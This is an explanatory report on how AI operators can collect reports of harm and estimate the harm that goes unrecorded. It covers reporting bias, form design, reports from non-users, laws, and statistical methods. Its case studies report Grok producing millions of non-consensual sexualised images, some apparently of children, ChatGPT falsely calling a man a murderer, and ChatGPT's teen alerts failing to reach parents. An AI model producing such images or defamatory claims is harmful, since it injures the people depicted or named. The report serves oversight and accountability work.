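Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Readiness is the group's number of reports per harm divided by the average number. The operator can calculate the left side of the equation. It can't observe either factor on the right, but it can assume an upper limit on readiness. If teenagers are at most 1.25 times as ready to report as other users, their relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so the chatbot harms them at least 40% more often than average.

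The conclusion depends on that limit. If teenagers might be twice as ready to report, the minimum falls to 0.875 and the figures no longer show any extra risk. Bias in the other direction can hide a harm. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports it half as readily will file its expected share of reports. Older people who don't know where the report button is could be such a group.

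Estimating the actual rate of harm takes stronger assumptions, because some people report when nothing harmful has happened. If a group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then

rate of harm in the group ≥ (β − f) / (t − f),

where t is how often harmed members of the group report, f is how often unharmed members report, and both are multiples of the average reporting rate. The formula requires t to be larger than f. With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half the group has suffered harm. If harmed people report ten times as often as the average user and unharmed people half as often, the minimum is about 11%. The reports are the same in both cases, so the operator needs some outside evidence, such as a survey, to choose between them.

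An operator that checks its reports every day also risks more false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random pattern to look alarming. Dai and colleagues therefore use a sequential test, which keeps the probability of ever wrongly flagging a group below a fixed limit, such as 5%, however often the operator checks. They also correct for the number of groups tested. On real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to suffer more harm, using only a fraction of the reports originally needed to identify them.

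For a chatbot, the operator would have to know what share of its users belong to each group. It may not know their ethnicity or income, but it does know the language, model version and length of each conversation, and could apply the same comparison to those. If conversations of more than 100 messages made up 2% of traffic and 20% of reports, they would be worth investigating. The test can't detect a fault that affects everyone equally, because no group's share of the reports would change. To detect such a fault, the operator would have to track the total number of reports, which also rises when the operator improves the reporting form.

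Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for a mainstream AI system that has all three parts. The nearest working example is in a hospital system, where clinicians report mistakes made by software that writes up their appointments. Grouping their comments revealed types of error that could endanger patients. But clinicians can recognise a wrong dose in their own notes, so they are better placed to report mistakes than most chatbot users. Dai and colleagues also warn that people may try to manipulate the reports, that a company could collect them and ignore the result, and that outside organisations often run out of money.

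#### What a good form asks for

A feedback form has to be quick for a frustrated user to fill in and give staff answers they can count. Frik and colleagues recommend thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that are visible without opening a menu, followed by a short list of problems and an optional text box. The list makes reports easy to sort, and the text explains them. In their tests, most people thought eight choices was a reasonable number. The form should let people select more than one problem and make clear that they can use the text box either to explain a choice or to raise something new.

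The wording of reporting options matters. Participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and didn't think of harassment. Few could say when a privacy or copyright option would apply, so Frik and colleagues suggest the label "Potential legal, copyright, or privacy issue", which users can choose without legal expertise. They also recommend a separate "Report a problem" link for people who think a thumbs-down is too trivial for what happened to them. This advice is based on 13 eBay users aged 36 to 70, so a companion chatbot for young adults would need its own tests.

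For a serious harm, the operator needs a description as well as a category. The developers who read reports in *WeAudit* particularly valued users' explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. Dai and colleagues suggest letting people describe a series of conversations over several weeks, because a form attached to a single answer gives them nowhere to describe a delusion that grew slowly. They also suggest asking users how serious the problem was and what the system should have done instead.

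The form should attach the conversation automatically, since most people won't go back to find it, and should include a notice that it does so. Most of the products Frik and colleagues examined did not explain who would read a report, what data it would include or what might happen next. Someone reporting a conversation about suicide or drugs could reasonably fear a call from the police. Users have less reason to keep quiet if they can see exactly what the operator will receive and can withdraw the report afterwards.

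## Reports from people harmed by someone else's use

People harmed by someone else's use of an AI product have no conversation of their own to report, and the user seldom complains for them. A man who makes a fake sexual image of a colleague has no complaint, because the product gave him what he asked for. The target of a scam rarely learns which company's model produced the voice or message. A person may never find out that a chatbot has said something false about them, because the answer appears on someone else's screen and that user has no reason to doubt it.

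### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social platform X and developed by xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence. According to a *Class Action Complaint* (2026) filed in California, xAI added a feature in December 2025 that let X users tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for an altered version, which Grok posted publicly. People used the feature to undress women and children in ordinary photos.

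Grok posted the images publicly, so the women could find them under their own posts and outside researchers could collect them. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those showed people who appeared to be women.

The campaign group CCDH then estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days, classified the sample largely with software, and scaled up the result. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, which implies roughly 3 million images. In 101 of the sexualised images in the sample, the person appeared to be a child, which implies about 23,000 such images in total.

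With only 101 such images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The definition matters more, because CCDH counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear and did not establish whether the person had consented or whether the original photo was already revealing. The New York Times made a narrower estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or 41% of what Grok posted. The problem was enormous by either estimate. However, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which the sample does not support. That figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and some of the images CCDH counted may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

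#### What the company and the regulators did

xAI first limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January it restricted image editing for everyone, as Muvija M (2026), in *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, reported. Virginia's attorney general later alleged that people could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Reuters also found Grok producing sexualised images of people even when the user said they had not consented. The company told Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, that it had tightened protections promptly and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police.

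Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. By 14 October, Ofcom had moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties and narrowed the case to illegal content and X's systems for reports and complaints (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). The European Commission's investigation was still open in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

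Some American officials tried to give victims ways to act for themselves. California's attorney general invited them to file complaints on his office's website, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Launches Investigation into xAI, Grok*. A group of attorneys general asked xAI to let all X users decide whether Grok may edit their content (Office of the Attorney General for the District of Columbia's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*). This would help X users protect what they post, but it would not help someone whose photo another person uploads.

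#### Where the lawsuits stand

The California class action was filed on 23 January 2026. A federal judge has since refused to pause the women's case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three Tennessee teenagers filed another class action in March. By July it had five plaintiffs and also named Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. The City of Baltimore also sued in March, seeking civil penalties and a court order under its consumer protection law (*Complaint*, 2026).

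On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX over sexualized images. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, with the number of violations to be proved at trial. Barmann (2026) notes in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that California's investigation, announced in January, had produced no public update by then.

xAI has gone to court too. In July it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse images with Grok, which Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes as the first such case. Musk's company also challenged Minnesota's law against sexually explicit AI deepfakes, but a judge declined to block the law in September (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)).

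#### Which channel could have caught it

Even a small random sample of outputs would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If 65% of the images were sexualised, the chance that ten random ones include none is 0.35¹⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. About one image in 200 appeared to show children, so a reviewer would have needed some 600 random images for a 95% chance of seeing one. Checking that many takes less than a day, which was feasible even if Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, as a report cited by Vergnolle says.

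It is therefore hard to believe that the company could not have known. Virginia alleges that the weak safeguards were deliberate. According to the state's lawsuit, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. If the allegation is right, better monitoring would have changed little. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk assessments X had produced under the EU's Digital Services Act mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

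A classifier can recognise a bikini but can't determine whether the woman in the picture agreed to the edit. On X, the operator had a clue, because it could check whether the account that asked for the edit had also posted the photo. A daily count of revealing edits to other people's photos would have given a rough measure of the abuse without any complaints. In the separate app, users upload the photo themselves, so this clue is missing and the operator depends much more on reports from outside.

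### A murder that never happened

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third, and that a court had sentenced him to 21 years in prison. Nobody had accused him of this. The answer also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. OpenAI responded that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that the web search it had since added improves accuracy.

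Holmen discovered the story only because he asked about himself. An employer who looked him up before an interview might have believed it, rejected him and never mentioned it. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned from members of the public in 2023 that ChatGPT described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

OpenAI's ordinary channels had little chance of catching this. Holmen could have clicked the thumbs-down, but that would have recorded only a bad answer, not that ChatGPT had called a man a murderer. A reviewer would have seen a polite question and a plausible reply, and couldn't have told from the text which parts were false. Software had the best chance. A model could flag answers that accuse a named person of a serious crime, and a second step could search for a published source. The first step would flag many true answers about real criminals, but the second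 should clear most of them. The check could still confuse two people with the same name, and it would miss damaging falsehoods that aren't about crimes, such as an invented bankruptcy.

Even after a report, a false statement is hard to remove, because a model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer can correct. OpenAI told noyb in an earlier case that it could block certain answers but could not correct them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped abruptly before writing certain names, including Brian Hood's. Such a block prevents the false accusation, but it also prevents true answers and affects everyone who shares the name.

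### What incident databases count

A public incident database could list the millions of Grok images as one entry and the single story about Holmen as another. These databases mostly collect press reports, so they include harms to non-users that an operator's own records may not show.

The 499 incidents that Li and colleagues studied came from two such databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, whose staff review each entry by hand. Two researchers labeled each incident with up to two harms, up to two affected groups and as many causes as applied. The most common cause was malicious use, in 198 incidents. Hallucination contributed to 56 incidents, and a failure of the product's safeguards contributed to 13. The most common type of harm was to people's autonomy, often through impersonation, and in all but one case it affected someone other than the user.

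Hallucination was a common cause of harm from text, while malicious use was the leading cause for images, audio and video. Operators of image and voice generators therefore probably need reports from non-users most, but they have little commercial reason to seek them. Li and colleagues expect improvement to require outside incentives or enforcement, because the user gets the benefit while a stranger bears the harm.

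These counts do not measure how often each harm occurs. The databases favour sensational cases, and Li and colleagues warn that they may also miss many uses of AI that people hide at work or in their studies. Companies also seldom have to publish the faults they find in their own products. The figure of 13 failed safeguards is especially weak evidence, because a journalist who sees a harmful image usually can't tell whether a safeguard failed or never existed.

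#### A rise in harm or a rise in attention?

Press bias also makes trends hard to read. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a method for this that borrows from epidemiology. It starts from the fact that a count of incidents mixes three things:

recorded incidents = use × harm per use × share of harms that somebody records.

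The analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total use separately for two periods. Incident databases supply only a minimum for the harm, and the analyst looks for better evidence elsewhere, such as surveys or official registers. If harm has grown faster than use, harm per use has risen. The two trends together give one of four results:

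| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Use falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that press reports of faked sexual images triple in a year while use of image generators doubles. If journalists covered the same share of cases in both years, harm per use rose by 50% and the problem is getting worse. But if a scandal made journalists 60% more likely to report a case, harm per use fell by about 6%, which would suggest that safeguards are starting to control the problem.

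Mengesha and colleagues found two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, and 12 for 2025, about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The estimated number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase must come from three of the 12 entries, which described large groups of users instead of individuals. One of the three drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The increase therefore shows mainly that more information had become public, so such a count should be treated as a minimum.

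The method requires the analyst to give no answer if experts' plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100. If the range is narrower, a computer simulation draws many possible values for harm and use and counts how often each of the four results occurs. Changes of less than about 5% count as no trend.

The method has no direct measure of press attention. It works best if the bias stays roughly constant between the two periods, or if the analyst can replace press reports with another source. Neither condition would have been easy to meet for Grok in January 2026, when attention rose within days. An operator is better placed than an outsider because it knows exactly how many images its product made. It could divide confirmed reports from non-users by that total, although publicising the report form would also raise the number of reports.

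### How to run an intake for non-users

The basic requirement is a public web form that people can find with a search engine and use without having an account or accepting the product's terms of service. When Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, the company sued her in Texas and argued that the terms she had accepted required her to sue there (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). A victim who knew of that case could reasonably hesitate to accept terms in order to report harm.

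The form should accept whatever the person has, which may be a link, a screenshot, a phone number or a friend's description of an answer. Sexual images of children are an exception, because sending one may itself be a crime, so the form should link to a hotline instead. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a service called Take It Down, which computes an image's fingerprint on the young person's device and shares only the fingerprint with platforms. StopNCII does the same for adults.

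#### How much proof to ask for

The proof of identity required should depend on what the person requests. Wrongly removing a sexual image does little damage, so a signed statement and contact details are enough. Correcting a statement about someone's criminal record needs stronger proof, because a convicted fraudster might try to have a true statement removed. The form should not reveal which user made an image or asked about the person reporting. Otherwise, a stalker could pose as a victim to find out what an ex-partner had been asking.

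Operators should also withhold the name of anyone who files a report from the user they accuse. In the California case, a judge let the women sue under pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. Requiring a guardian's consent does not always protect a child who reports, because the guardian may be the person the child is reporting. One plaintiff in the Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photo of her at age 11 (SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026)).

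#### Hotlines, banks and other trusted reporters

Some organisations, such as child protection hotlines, see many cases and make few mistakes, so the operator can give them a direct contact and read their reports first. For scams, banks may be more useful, since victims usually contact them first. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not given users adequate tools to report scam adverts, some of which impersonate public figures with AI. Meta can still contest the finding. The Commission suggested that Meta exchange warning signs with trusted third parties, including banks. Similarly, a bank with a recording of a fraudulent call could send a transcript to the operator of a voice generator, which could search its logs for the same words.

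#### From an output back to an account

The search is the step that turns a stranger's report into evidence about the product. For an image, it could work like this:

1. Software computes a perceptual hash of the reported image and compares it with stored hashes of everything the generator has made.
2. A person checks any match, because two different images can occasionally have similar hashes.
3. The operator finds the account behind the image and looks for other pictures made from the same photo, then for other victims.
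4. It preserves the evidence before it closes the account, and reports to the police or a hotline where the law requires.

Storage is a minor obstacle. One common type of perceptual hash is 32 bytes, so hashes of all 4.6 million images in CCDH's study would fit in about 150 megabytes. The operator could keep the hashes after deleting the images, but it would have to tell users, since a hash linked to an account is still personal data.

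A false statement is harder to trace. The operator can search for the person's name, but the search may also turn up private conversations that have nothing to do with the report. Software could reduce this intrusion by showing staff only the sentences that make the reported claim and the number of users who received it.

The search will often find nothing. The user may have deleted the conversation, a business customer may have had zero data retention, or the image may have come from another company's model or an open one. The operator should then tell the person only that it found no match, because its product may still have made the image.

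### What the law requires

Several laws now require companies to accept reports from people who are not their customers, although lawmakers wrote most of them for platforms that host content.

| Law | Route for the person harmed | In force | Main limit for AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Ask a company to correct false personal data, with a reply normally due within a month | 25 May 2018 | Models are hard to correct |
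| EU Digital Services Act | Notify a hosting service of illegal content | 17 February 2024 for all hosting services | Fits a private chatbot's own answers poorly |
| UK Online Safety Act | Report illegal content, or content harmful to children, and complain about it | 17 March and 25 July 2025 | Leaves out some chatbots |
| US Take It Down Act | Have an intimate image, real or AI-made, removed within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 for the removal process | Mainly covers platforms for user content |

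The British dates come from Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. The UK Act treats an AI-made image shared on a platform like any other post. But according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. The Act wouldn't cover a false accusation from such a chatbot. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

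Laws on reporting AI incidents, by contrast, require companies to inform the authorities but give victims no way to report harm themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it has separate rules for high-risk systems. Mengesha and colleagues note that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious, and that nobody has to publish the reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to a few frontier developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a false murder story about one man would not qualify.

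## Estimating the harm that every channel missed

An operator with good detection software, a busy complaints desk and a reporting form for outsiders still doesn't know how much harm went unnoticed. It can estimate the number of missed cases, even though it can't list them, using four methods: random samples, a correction for classifier errors, a comparison of two channels, and planted tests backed by user surveys. Each method depends on an assumption that is easy to get wrong.

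### Reading a random sample

The most dependable method is to have people read conversations drawn at random from all traffic. Because neither software nor users choose the conversations, a harm no one has thought of is as likely to turn up as a familiar one.

The difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose readers go through n conversations and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

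upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean conversations, an operator can be fairly confident that harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But at a million conversations a day, that could still mean nearly 1,000 harmful ones.

By the same rule, if one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, readers need to go through about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one. At three minutes each, that is 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one person. If they found three cases, the true rate could still be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 10,000. An estimate accurate to within about 20% would take around 100 cases, which means reading about a million conversations.

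These figures assume that readers recognise every harmful conversation. If they recognise only 70%, they need about 43,000 readings instead of 30,000. A sample of any size will still miss harms that leave no trace in a transcript and conversations that the operator no longer holds.

#### Sampling more where the score is high

Most of this reading is spent on harmless conversations. An operator can save effort by reading a larger share of the conversations that a classifier scores highly, as Meta does with posts, and then weighting the results back to the whole:

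estimated total = sum over groups of (conversations in the group × harmful share of those read).

Consider the classifier from the earlier rare-harm calculation, which flagged 10,089 of a million conversations. There were 100 harmful conversations, of which it flagged 90. A team that can read 10,000 conversations might get this result:

| Group | Conversations | Read | Harmful found | Conversations each one stands for | Estimated harmful |
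|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,089 | 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 91 |
| Not flagged | 989,911 | 9,000 | 0 | 110 | 0 |

The estimate of 91 is close to the true total of 100. With a simple random sample of 10,000, the team would find one harmful conversation on average, and its estimate would typically be off by about 100. The weighted estimate is typically off by about 45, as accurate as a random sample five times as large.

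Nearly all the remaining risk is in the unflagged group. If the team found one harmful conversation there, the estimate would jump from 91 to 201, and it would jump just as much if a reader mistook a harmless conversation for a harmful one. If readers made that mistake with one harmless conversation in 1,000, they would make it about nine times among the 9,000, and the weighting would turn those nine mistakes into nearly 1,000 nonexistent cases. So a second person should check every conversation there that a reader judges harmful.

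Even if reviewers find no harm in the sample from the unflagged group, the group could still contain up to 330 cases by the rule above. Reading this group is dull, but an operator who skips it will estimate only the harm its classifier can already detect.

### Correcting a flag rate for the classifier's mistakes

It is much cheaper to count the classifier's flags and correct the count for its known error rates. The correction uses specificity, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier rightly leaves unmarked, which is one minus the false alarm rate. Some flags are correct and some are false alarms:

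flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving this for prevalence gives

true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the rare-harm calculation, the flag rate was 1.0089%, recall was 90% and specificity was 99%. The formula gives 0.000089 / 0.89 = 0.0001, or 0.01%, which is correct.

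It works there only because the specificity is known exactly. The next table keeps the same flag rate and recall but changes the specificity by a twentieth of a percentage point:

| Specificity | Estimated prevalence | Harmful conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| 98.95% | −0.046% | impossible |
| 99.00% | 0.010% | 100 |
| 99.05% | 0.066% | about 660 |

Nearly all the flags are false alarms, so a small change in the assumed number of false alarms greatly changes the estimated rate of harm. The estimate is much less sensitive to recall, and would rise only from 0.010% to 0.011% if recall were 80% instead of 90%.

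Measuring the classifier's specificity precisely enough is impractical. To know it to within 0.05 percentage points, the operator would have to check the classifier on about 150,000 conversations that people had confirmed to be harmless, and the table shows that this margin is still too wide. Estimating the prevalence to within half its value would take about 19 million such conversations. Reading a random sample to estimate the prevalence directly would be far less work.

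The correction is much more useful for common behaviours. If 10% of conversations contain flattery, a classifier with the same error rates flags 9.9% of all conversations. Assuming a specificity of 99.05% instead of 99% then changes the estimate only from 10% to 10.05%.

The specificity can also change after the operator measures it, for example if users begin to write more dark fiction and set off more false alarms. If specificity fell by 0.05 points, an operator still using the old value would estimate that harm had risen more than sixfold, even though the real rate had not changed.

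### Comparing what two channels found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching more. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. An operator can use this method, called capture-recapture, with two monitoring channels.

Suppose that in one month software finds 400 confirmed cases of harm, complaints reveal 50, and 10 cases are in both lists. Software caught 10 of the 50 cases that users complained about, or 20%. If it catches 20% of all cases, its 400 cases come from a total of 2,000:

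estimated total = cases in list A × cases in list B / cases in both = 400 × 50 / 10 = 2,000.

The operator knows of 440 different cases (400 + 50 − 10), so the estimate implies that both channels missed 1,560.

Because the overlap is only 10, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 1,200 to 4,000. Mistakes in the lists can also distort the estimate. If staff fail to notice that five of the complaints concern conversations the software had already flagged, the overlap falls to five and the estimate doubles. If 100 of the 400 software cases are false alarms, the estimate is 500 too high.

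#### When the channels are not independent

The calculation assumes that users are no more or less likely to complain about a case because it is one that software can catch. This is often untrue. Users and software both tend to notice blatant cases, as in this invented example:

| Kind of case | True number | Found by software | Found by complaints | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 9 |
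| Subtle | 5,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| All | 6,000 | 400 | 50 | 9.4 |

The operator would see almost the same figures as before and again estimate about 2,000 cases, when there are 6,000. The overlap consists almost entirely of blatant cases, so the calculation greatly overestimates the share of all harm that the software finds.

The estimate is too high instead when the channels catch different harms. Suppose there are 1,000 cases involving self-harm and 1,000 involving bad financial advice. Software finds 390 of the first kind and 10 of the second, while complaints reveal 10 of the first and 40 of the second. Only about four cases would be in both lists, so the estimate would be about 5,000 when the true total is 2,000. An operator that responds well to flags can also cause an overestimate, because a user who has received help has less reason to complain.

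Calculating separately for each type and severity of harm reduces both errors. However, it requires enough overlap between the lists within each group, and the subtle cases in the table would usually have none. Ordinary human review can't serve as one of the two lists if reviewers read only what software has flagged, because every case they found would be in both. A random sample is the best second list because it is independent of the software by design, but the operator then has to do the large amount of reading that random samples require.

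The estimate entirely leaves out harms that neither channel can detect. If a chatbot has convinced satisfied users of something false, and no classifier is designed to detect it, the operator's three figures would be the same whether there were ten such users or 10,000.

### Planting cases with known answers

An operator can also measure recall by creating test conversations that ought to raise an alarm and counting how many do. It can then scale up the number of real cases it found:

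estimated total = real cases found / share of planted cases found.

For example, if staff plant 200 harmful conversations and the system catches 120, its recall is 60%. If it caught 300 real cases in the same month, the estimated total is 500, including 200 that it missed. Because of chance variation, the total could be between about 450 and 560.

The greater risk is that planted conversations differ from real ones. Testers know what they are supposed to express and usually express it clearly. If the system catches only 20% of real cases, the true total is 1,500.

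Outsiders can plant cases as well, without access to the operator's data, though they see only whether the final response arrives.

#### Did ChatGPT alert parents?

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced on 18 August that a new mode would turn on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's can receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since the launch, eating disorders.

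No parent received an alert in the Common Sense Media tests that Fowler reported, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour. *ChatGPT for Teens*, by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, describes the set-up. The testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account before starting. They played four invented teenagers aged 13 to 17, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. All the conversations were explicit about these problems from the first few exchanges.

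The institute did receive four alerts in its longer tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one 13-year-old's account, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged in advance to call for crisis resources. Two alerts arrived, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of them serious, and received two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation that triggered it, which makes it harder for a parent to judge the urgency.

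OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesman is quoted in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) as saying that a link between two accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers "didn't wait long enough". When OpenAI reviewed a draft of the report, it put the delay at about three hours, a figure it has since added to a help page. The institute rechecked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. None had produced an alert, so the institute kept its conclusion.

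The objection weakens the result but does not overturn it. Even with no alerts from 12 accounts, the system's recall could be as high as 22%. If only six of the 12 had been linked for long enough (a hypothetical figure), the upper limit would be 39%, which would still be poor for explicit messages about suicide. The delay is itself a problem, because a parent who links the accounts on a bad evening may wrongly assume that the alerts are already working.

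CCDH ran a similar test in October and waited longer. It linked four 13-year-olds' accounts to parents' accounts in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada and left them for at least a day. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* reports that the researchers asked each account the same 30 questions, ten of them about suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions on that subject. The American and Canadian parents received nothing, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the tests.

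| Test | Teen accounts | Time linked beforehand | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, single conversations | More than 12, new and free | Some under three hours, some over | None |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, weeks of prompts before launch | One, paid | Not comparable, as testing lasted weeks | Two, after three hours and three days |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, weeks of prompts after launch | One, paid | Not comparable, as testing lasted weeks | Two, within an hour |
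| CCDH | Four, new and free | At least a day | Three, to two of the four parents |

CCDH's result counts against the institute's conclusion that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is, because two new free accounts triggered alerts within minutes. In the institute's tests, the accounts with a long history were also paid accounts with plenty of time for the link to become active, so any of the three could have been the reason for the alerts. CCDH's result fits OpenAI's point about activation better. Neither explanation accounts for the lack of alerts in the United States and Canada, and one account per country is too few to conclude that the alerts work only in Europe.

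Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) relays CCDH's statement that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in "almost all cases", which sounds much worse than alerting two parents out of four. Both descriptions can be true if CCDH counted conversations, since there were only three alerts for 120 questions. But one alert may be enough for a parent, so the share of parents alerted is the better measure of whether the feature works. Counting separately by subject is fairer, and none of the four parents received an alert about eating disorders.

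OpenAI said that it was reviewing CCDH's findings and that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products. Such inconsistency would matter for ranking ChatGPT against its competitors, but it doesn't affect whether the two North American parents should have received an alert.

These tests used explicit messages, so the system probably catches a smaller share of teenagers who only hint at distress. The tests also can't measure false alarms, and a system that alerted every parent every day would have passed. A fuller test would include harmless conversations, such as a pupil's questions for an essay on suicide prevention. Alerts also can't help teenagers whose accounts aren't covered by the system. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13, but it never moved those accounts to the teen mode.

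Planted cases can also test the complaint channel. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes such a test. A missing reply doesn't prove that nobody read the report or acted on it, but getting only one reply in 20 gives users little reason to report again.

### Asking users what happened

A survey can reveal harms that don't appear in the operator's records, including those that happened after the user closed the chat. As with the Instagram survey, the best questions are about particular experiences in a recent period, such as following a chatbot's medical advice that turned out to be wrong. If the question is about harm in general, each person has to decide what counts.

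The main problem is who answers. Suppose an operator writes to 20,000 users chosen at random, 2,000 reply, and 60 of those, or 3%, report a certain harm. Sampling error is only about 0.75 percentage points either way. But the people who reply may differ from those who don't:

true share = observed share / (observed share + k × (1 − observed share)),

where k is how many times as likely harmed users are to reply as other users. If harmed users are three times as likely to reply because they are angry, the true share is about 1%. If they are a third as likely because many have stopped using the product, it is about 8.5%. The operator can narrow this range by phoning a sample of those who didn't reply, or by paying people to take part so that more of them do.

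Surveys are also poor at measuring rare harms. If one respondent in 200 ticks the wrong box, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will appear about 50 times as common as it is. Like complaints, surveys miss harms that people haven't noticed.

An outside body can run a survey without the company's help and include people who have never used the product. In 2026 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. It was designed to measure how children use AI assistants and companions, not how often these products harm them, but the same sample could be used for both. It would be large enough to measure common experiences, but a harm that affected one child in 1,000 would appear only about twice.

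Operators, unlike outside bodies, can compare the survey answers with their own records. With respondents' permission, staff could check how many of the 60 harmed users had ever triggered a flag or filed a complaint. If software had flagged six of them, its recall for this harm would be about 10%, at least among people who notice the harm and answer surveys.

### What published estimates would need

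Companies could publish the results of this work, as social platforms do with prevalence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for this in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written when the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They pointed out that nobody outside the companies knew how often chatbots gave wrong medical advice or defamed people.

They proposed that for each kind of harmful output, a company should explain how it defines and detects the harm, report how often users encountered it, and describe its safeguards with evidence of how well they work. If the output also breaks the terms of service, the company should say how it enforces them and whether that works. The reports would cover people who use AI to hurt others, users who rely on wrong answers, and harmful outputs that users didn't ask for, such as the sexualised avatars that the app Lensa made from women's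 selfies.

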